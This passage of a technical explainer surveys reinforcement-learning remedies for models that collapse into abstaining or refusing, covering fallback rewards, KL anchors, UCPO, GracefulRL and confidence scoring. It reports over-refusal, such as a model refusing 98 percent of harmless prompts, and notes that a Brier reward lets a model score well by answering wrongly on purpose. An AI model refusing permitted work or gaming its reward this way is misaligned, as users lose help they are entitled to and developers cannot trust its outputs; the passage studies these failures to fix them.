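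If the safe response instead earns a reward of 0.55, a run that starts at an answer rate of 35 percent would collapse without an entropy bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, it passes the tipping point and settles at about 96 percent. In this model, an entropy bonus therefore favours whichever outcome is risk-dominant, so it protects attempts only when attempting is risk-dominant.

The timing of an entropy bonus also matters, because recovery is slow once the model has almost stopped answering. Suppose that answering is worth 0.725 more than refusing, but the answer rate has already fallen to 0.00005 percent. Adding an entropy bonus of 0.1 triples the push towards answering, but recovery still takes about 0.9 million units of time, compared with 2.8 million without it.

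The best experimental result for a KL anchor comes from applying it early, strongly and selectively. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* applied an anchor to harmless prompts, which helped to reduce over-refusal. The anchor used the usual KL direction, but its weight was 1, at least 20 times the typical values that Che and colleagues list. The model was also still answering most harmless prompts, so the anchor's pull had not faded. By the balance formula, a payoff gap of −0.5 with a weight of 1 lowers an answer rate of 88 percent only to 82 percent. Because the anchor excluded harmful prompts, it didn't hold back the refusals that the training was meant to teach. This approach requires the developer to know in advance which prompts should be answered, which is easier with labelled safety data than with factual questions that the model may be unable to answer.

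## Changing the penalty, the advantage or the objective

Exploration terms counteract the payoff gap but don't remove it. The remaining remedies change the rewards, how training converts them into advantages, the training objective, or the actions available to the model.

### A fallback reward that follows the success rate

The simplest change is to make the reward for falling back lower than what the model currently gets by trying. Arora and colleagues tested this as online reward tuning. They kept a running estimate $\hat p_S$ of the share of samples that succeed, and set the fallback reward to $\alpha\hat p_S$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If 40 percent of samples succeed and $\alpha=0.8$, the fallback reward is 0.32. This reward rises as the model improves, so the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed value.

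In the maze, this rule produced usable policies, whereas a fixed reward of 0.4 had sent the agent to the safe square every time. On mathematics, the rule failed in the opposite way because both language models stopped abstaining.

Shared weights are a likely reason. The estimate $\hat p_S$ counts every sample, including fallbacks, so attempts succeed at least that often on average. Falling back therefore earns less than attempting on average across all questions, which pushes a shared bias towards attempting everything. Falling back still earns more on a question with a success chance below $\alpha\hat p_S$, but the other questions can outweigh it. The earlier collapse on mixed questions works the same way, except that the shared bias moves towards falling back.

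### Generous first, then strict

Bottman and Oblomkov propose changing the payoffs once during training. When $pr/b$ is below 1, the model's attempts have to improve before safe responses replace them. The developer therefore starts with more generous payoffs that put $pr/b$ above 1, so that the model keeps making attempts and their success rate $p_t$ rises. The developer switches to the stricter payoffs they actually want once $p_t r/b$ exceeds 1 under those payoffs.

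They tested this on the Datalog problems, where the safe response is an unsupported claim. On the easier problems, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated from the original success rate. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.866 by then, so the true ratio was 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the model gave the honest verdict on 89 to 99 percent of the problems at stake. All four models trained at 0.95 from the start fell below 50 percent before recovering.

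The harder problems were a stricter test because models trained on them at the target ratio of 0.92 from the start did not recover in time. The generous phase was 200 steps of the sharpening described earlier, which raised the ratio at the target payoffs to 1.07.

| Harder problems, three seeds each | Lowest honesty | Honesty after 160 steps at the target payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Target payoffs from the start | 4–15% | 20–47% |
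| Sharpened first | at least 67% | 78–82% |

The sharpened models trained for 200 more steps in total, and the others were still slowly recovering when their runs ended, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

The first phase can help even when the model's attempts don't improve. In one run on the easier problems, a lottery replaced the checker during the generous phase, so the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, the ratio $p_t r/b$ was only 0.93, but the model's honesty recovered from a low of 29 percent to end at 83 percent. The model had already learned the right verdict on the other class of problems by the time of the cut, so those problems no longer pushed it towards the unsupported claim. The rule of waiting until the ratio passes 1 may be stricter than necessary.

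For abstention, the equivalent schedule would start with a low error penalty and raise it to $\lambda$ once $\lambda<p_t/(1-p_t)$. A model that improved from 70 to 80 percent accuracy during the first phase could then be trained with a penalty of almost 4 instead of 2.33. But the first phase may also train the model to stop abstaining. In Bottman and Oblomkov's GSM8K runs at a low penalty, the model ended up abstaining on 1 to 3 percent of problems. At those rates, only about 8 to 22 percent of groups of eight would contain an abstention when the penalty rises.

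*KARL* (2026) also trains in two stages, and it estimates what the model knows as training proceeds. It uses the results within each group to judge whether a question is within the model's knowledge, and rewards a correct answer or an abstention accordingly. The first stage explores the boundary of that knowledge while avoiding what the paper calls the "abstention trap". The second turns wrong answers beyond the boundary into abstentions. The paper reports fewer hallucinations and high accuracy on data both like and unlike the training set.

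But estimates from a single group are noisy. A model that answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time produces no correct answer in about 17 percent of groups of eight. A method that treats such a group as proof that the model cannot answer the question will sometimes teach it to abstain when it could learn to answer. This error matters more early in training, which is a reason to delay the reward for abstention.

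### Penalizing refusals of harmless requests

In safety training, the developer often knows better which prompts deserve an answer, and can deduct reward for refusing those. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to list possible harms before responding. They then applied GRPO with groups of four and a reward of 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation system gave the response. A refusal is safe, so this reward favours it even on harmless prompts. In a second version, they subtracted 0.3 whenever the model refused a prompt that a safety judge had classified as safe.

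False refusals by Qwen3-8B on the harmless prompts of XSTest fell slightly, from 36.1 to 32.0 percent. Correct refusals of unsafe prompts changed even less, from 92.7 to 92.0 percent, and the model still produced no harmful completions on a separate set of dangerous requests.

The penalty may have had little effect for two reasons, both related to how responses are compared within a group. First, if all four responses refuse, all four lose 0.3 and their advantages remain zero. A related 7-billion-parameter model refused 98 percent of the harmless prompts after supervised training on refusals alone, and at that rate only 8 percent of groups of four contain a response that isn't a refusal. Second, in a mixed group, dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the effect of the penalty's size. If two refusals and two helpful answers have equal risk scores, their advantages are −1 and +1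 whether the penalty is 0.3 or 3. A heavier penalty would help only where the moderation scores also differ. Kim and colleagues did not test other weights, so these explanations remain unconfirmed.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* instead rewards usefulness directly. A reward model scores each response for safety ($r_s$), utility ($r_u$) and honesty ($r_o$), and the reward depends on the type of prompt:

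$$R=\begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt,}\\ \min\!\left(r_s,\ \tfrac13(r_s+r_u+r_o)\right) & \text{for a harmless prompt.}\end{cases}$$

Responses in an invalid format get zero. Suppose a refusal of a harmless prompt scores 0.95 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.6 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. On safety alone, the refusal scores 0.05 higher. Under the second line, the refusal gets 0.55, the average of its three scores, and the helpful answer gets 0.83. Taking the minimum also prevents a high utility score from offsetting a low safety score.

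The full method, Beacon, combines this reward with the KL anchor on harmless prompts and with supervised training on safe example responses. In the earlier tests on Qwen3-8B, the reward and the anchor together removed most of the over-refusal. The model based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the worst case under plain GRPO, had an over-refusal rate of 25.6 percent under GRPO and 0.4 percent with Beacon. Its harmful responses fell from 12.4 to 3.1 percent on one set of dangerous requests but rose slightly, from 18.8 to 20.9 percent, on another.

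The supervised examples still give a training signal when every sample in a group is unsafe, because they directly raise the probability of a written response. On Qwen3-8B, they raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24 to 50 percent. Supervised examples of good answers could in principle also get a model that refuses everything to answer again, but the paper doesn't test that case.

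### Scoring abstentions separately from answers

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, argue that a fixed reward for abstaining fails because of how GRPO compares it with the group's average. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention $r_u$ and a wrong answer 0, and let $P_r$, $P_u$ and $P_w$ be their shares of the group. The abstention's advantage is

$$A_u=\frac{r_u(P_r+P_w)-P_r}{\sigma},$$

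where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is negative exactly when the share of correct answers among the attempts is above $r_u$. A strong model therefore stops abstaining, including in the groups where it still makes mistakes. In a weak model, abstentions can take most of the positive weight. With one correct answer, three wrong ones, four abstentions and $r_u=0.8$, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.15, but the four abstentions have a total of 2.67.

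Zeng and colleagues call this pattern an advantage bias. But on a single question, the sign of $A_u$ follows from applying Chow's rule to the sample, so the sign isn't wrong in itself. The imbalance does harm when one fixed reward is used across different models and questions of very different difficulty, and when updates from hard questions change the model's behavior on easy ones.

In their experiments, the effect of a fixed abstention reward depended heavily on the model. They trained two models on the same mathematics problems, with the same abstention rewards and groups of eight. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 19 percent on five mathematics tests before training, ended up abstaining on every training problem when the reward was 0.5 or 0.8. Qwen3-8B, which averaged 75 percent, hardly ever abstained.

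UCPO scores the two kinds of response in separate channels. It normalizes the rewards of attempts against other attempts only. An abstention then gets the advantage of a correct answer multiplied by

$$\gamma=\frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}\,(1-P_u)-\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}\,P_u.$$

The first term encourages abstaining when errors are common and abstentions are rare, and the second discourages it when attempts succeed and abstentions are common. In the group above, $\gamma$ is about 0.09, so the correct answer gets 1.73 and the four abstentions share 0.62.

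This rule works against blanket abstention and blanket answering, but it doesn't reproduce Chow's threshold. In very large groups, with a separate setting for each question, training stops changing the abstention rate where $\gamma=0$, which is at 22 percent if attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, 44 percent if they succeed half the time, and 72 percent if they succeed 10 percent of the time. The model therefore answers every question some of the time and abstains the rest, and the developer cannot set the balance by specifying how bad an error is.

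The test results for Llama show the trade-off. Zeng and colleagues report precision and F1 scores, from which these average shares follow:

| | Mathematics, plain GRPO | Mathematics, UCPO | General questions, plain GRPO | General questions, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 19% | 49% | 36% |
| Wrong | 80% | 42% | 51% | 17% |
| Abstained | 0% | 39% | 0% | 47% |

On mathematics, UCPO nearly halved the errors with almost no loss of correct answers, whereas with a fixed reward of 0.8 the model answered only about 2 percent of the test problems correctly. On the general questions, which were multiple choice, UCPO lowered the share of correct answers by 13 points, though Zeng and colleagues point out that some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses. The adaptive multiplier is essential, because without it abstention rose to about 80 percent on both kinds of question.

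UCPO also discards any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. UCPO therefore never directly trains the model to abstain on questions the model always gets wrong, and a model that already abstains on everything gets no training signal to recover.

*TIAR* (2026) reweights the advantages after normalization, so the division can't cancel the weight as it can cancel a change in the reward. A lone attempt faces an effective penalty of one under standard GRPO. Multiplying its advantage by 4.5 when it is negative would make the average advantage proportional to $q-4.5(1-q)$ and restore the intended threshold of 82 percent. The same factor would be too harsh in groups where the division hadn't removed the penalty, so the correct weight depends on the group.

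The published tests of *TIAR* don't show whether its reweighting prevents collapse, because they used an error penalty of 1, at which the effective and intended penalties are equal. The main setting, the inversion weight, had fairly little effect on how the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information. Between weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, none of six abstention F1 scores (which combine missed and unnecessary abstentions) changed by more than 4.5 points. The paper suggests varying the weight during training to make convergence more stable.

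### Maximizing logarithms of probabilities

GracefulRL, the alternative objective that avoided collapse in the Minesweeper and mathematics runs, changes what training maximizes. For a fallback reward $c$, Arora and colleagues replace the expected reward, $p_S+c\,p_F$, with

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\,\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, and the second does so as error becomes certain. At $c=0$ only success counts, and at $c=1$ only avoiding errors does.

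The logarithm removes the factor that makes the ordinary gradient vanish. With $g_S$ and $g_E$ again standing for the average gradients of the log-probability of successes and errors, the gradient of $p_S$ is $p_S g_S$, so that of $\log p_S$ is just $g_S$. The gradient of the whole objective is

$$(1-c)\,g_S-c\,\frac{p_E}{1-p_E}\,g_E.$$

As the model approaches total fallback, $p_E$ and the error term approach zero, but $(1-c)g_S$ remains. Arora and colleagues prove that the size of the whole gradient stays above a fixed positive value there, provided that $g_S$ doesn't vanish, which means some change to the weights can still make success more likely.

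For a single prompt with answer rate $x$ and success chance $q$, the push on the log-odds of attempting is

$$(1-x)\left[(1-c)-\frac{c\,x(1-q)}{1-x(1-q)}\right].$$

At $c=0.8$, $q=0.95$ and an answer rate of 0.1 percent, this is about 0.2, more than a thousand times the push from the expected reward.

The new objective also has a different optimum. If $q$ is above $c$, the push favours attempting at every answer rate, which agrees with Chow's threshold. If $q$ is below $c$, the answer rate settles at $(1-c)/(1-q)$ instead of zero. With $c=0.8$ and a 25 percent chance of success, the model still attempts an answer in 27 percent of its responses, and 20 percent of all its responses are errors. Like the reverse KL penalty, GracefulRL keeps some attempts in the samples even though they lower the expected reward.

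In practice, training has to estimate these logarithms from samples. For a group of $N$ responses with $N_S$ successes and $N_F$ fallbacks, the algorithm gives each success a score of $(1-c)/N_S$, gives each response that isn't an error a further $c/(N_S+N_F)$, and subtracts the group's mean. Suppose one response attempts the prompt and the rest fall back. A success then gets exactly the advantage it would get in mean-only training, while an error's advantage shrinks from $-c(N-1)/N$ to $-c/N$. With 32 samples and $c=0.8$, a rare attempt has a positive average advantage if its chance of success is above 11 percent, compared with 80 percent in mean-only training. (A smoothing constant that the researchers added in their language-model runs raises the 11 percent to about 20.)

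The sampled update therefore helps mainly by punishing rare errors less. A group with no attempts still gives no signal, so GracefulRL is better suited to preventing a collapse than to reversing a complete one. It can also fail when the fallback reward is high and the groups are small. In the maze at $c=0.8$, runs with groups of 16 or 32 samples collapsed to the safe square, while runs with groups of 64 sometimes reached the goal.

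On mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps with 32 samples per problem. They mixed five values of $c$ from 0 to 0.8, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for 0.8. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, switching from the least to the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

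These figures imply that the cautious model solved at most 18 percent of the problems and was right on at most two thirds of those it answered. With $c=0.8$, its average reward was therefore at most 0.76, slightly below the 0.80 for abstaining on everything. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer only when its chance of success is above 80 percent, so by its nominal reward it still answers too often on this test, as expected from the changed optimum. But a user who wants some problems solved would prefer it to a model that solves none.

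The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the average abstention F1 score was 0.47 with the instruction for $c=0.2$ and 0.68 with the instruction for $c=0.8$. In Minesweeper, a fallback reward improved play. The model trained without one cleared 67.4 percent of boards and hit a mine on 17 percent. At $c=0.5$, the model trained with one cleared 77.4 percent and hit a mine on 6 percent. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines keeps the model in positions where it can still win.

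### Requiring an answer and a confidence

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence $u$ between 0 and 1. After training, the developer shows the answer only if $u$ exceeds Chow's threshold. The error penalty no longer affects training, so one trained model can serve users with different tolerances for error.

The Brier rule scores the stated confidence $u$ as $1-(Y-u)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is $q$, the average score changes with $u$ at the rate $2(q-u)$, so the score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. This rate has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes cautious, because even an answer given with zero confidence is still graded as right or wrong.

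The Brier rule alone creates a new problem, because a model can also score well by being reliably wrong and admitting it. If it is right 30 percent of the time and reports 0.3, its average score is 0.79. If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0, its score is 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of weight $w$ for correctness:

$$r=w\,Y+1-(Y-u)^2.$$

The average reward now changes with accuracy at the rate $w-1+2u$. With $w=0$, this rate is negative whenever the confidence is below one half, so training makes the model less accurate on the hard questions. With $w=1$, the rate is zero at a confidence of zero, so greater accuracy does not raise the average reward of a model that reports zero confidence. With any weight above 1, greater accuracy raises the average reward at every confidence.

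They used a weight of 2 and the same mix of easy and hard factual questions that had led to collapse when the model could abstain. The share answered is the fraction of questions for which the model's reported confidence passed the threshold.

| Model | Easy questions answered | Accuracy | Mean squared error of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, at the start | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
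| The same after training (three seeds) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training (one seed) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the easy answers, although its true accuracy on easy questions was above 90 percent. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they estimated confidence. They used a linear probe on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, which may have missed some of what the model knew. They did not test confidence stated in words, which they note can reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

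The benefit of a Brier score depends on having a training signal at every level of confidence. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the score constant below the deployment threshold. The gradient there vanished, and performance never exceeded that of the unmodified score.

### The comparison with RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) had already combined correctness with a Brier score. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state its confidence in words and uses the reward $Y-(Y-u)^2$. Apart from a constant, this is the formula above with $w=1$, the borderline case. The incentive to answer correctly is proportional to the stated confidence, so it is weak on problems where the model states low confidence.

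Arora and colleagues compared RLCR with GracefulRL on four sets of mathematics and science problems. They gave both methods the same training data, number of samples and learning rate, and varied RLCR's threshold after training. With both the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, GracefulRL had a higher success rate at a lower error rate across the whole range.

Judging by its training curves, RLCR seems to put too little weight on correctness. In the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME peaked at about step 400 and then declined while the Brier score kept improving. The smaller model learned to report only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A correctness weight of 2 would have made the incentive to answer correctly six times as strong at a confidence of 0.1, but the comparison didn't include that weight.

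It therefore doesn't show whether a model should learn to abstain during training or only report its confidence. GracefulRL also maximizes a logarithm of the success rate, which may itself improve problem solving. Arora and colleagues suggest training calibration with a similar objective, which would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of learning to abstain.

### Where each remedy can fail

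A penalty tuned on one model can be unsafe for another, as Zeng and colleagues' results on two models show. A penalty that suits a model at the start of training may also become too lenient as the model improves. Confidence reports avoid this problem because the developer sets the penalty after training. GracefulRL reduces it but still needs larger groups at high values of $c$, which require more compute at every training step.

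Penalties for refusal depend on labels that identify harmless prompts. InvThink gets these labels from a safety judge, and Beacon gets them from how its training data is divided. If a harmful prompt is labeled harmless, the reward discourages a refusal that the developer wanted. Borderline requests, on which over-refusal is most common, are also the hardest to label. For factual questions, the equivalent label would indicate whether the model can answer, which changes as it learns.

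Requiring an answer makes sense when a wrong answer in training has no consequence beyond a low score. It is unsuitable for dangerous requests, where the attempt itself is the harm. Training would have to teach the model to write dangerous content and rely on a filter to withhold it, so anyone who removed the filter would have a model trained to comply. The requirement is also a problem for agents that edit files or databases. A developer can let an agent make mistakes in a simulation, but a confidence report attached to its final answer comes too late if an earlier step has already deleted the data. Such an agent has to learn the fallback as an action, such as restoring a backup or handing over to a person, which brings back the risk of collapse that confidence reports were meant to remove.
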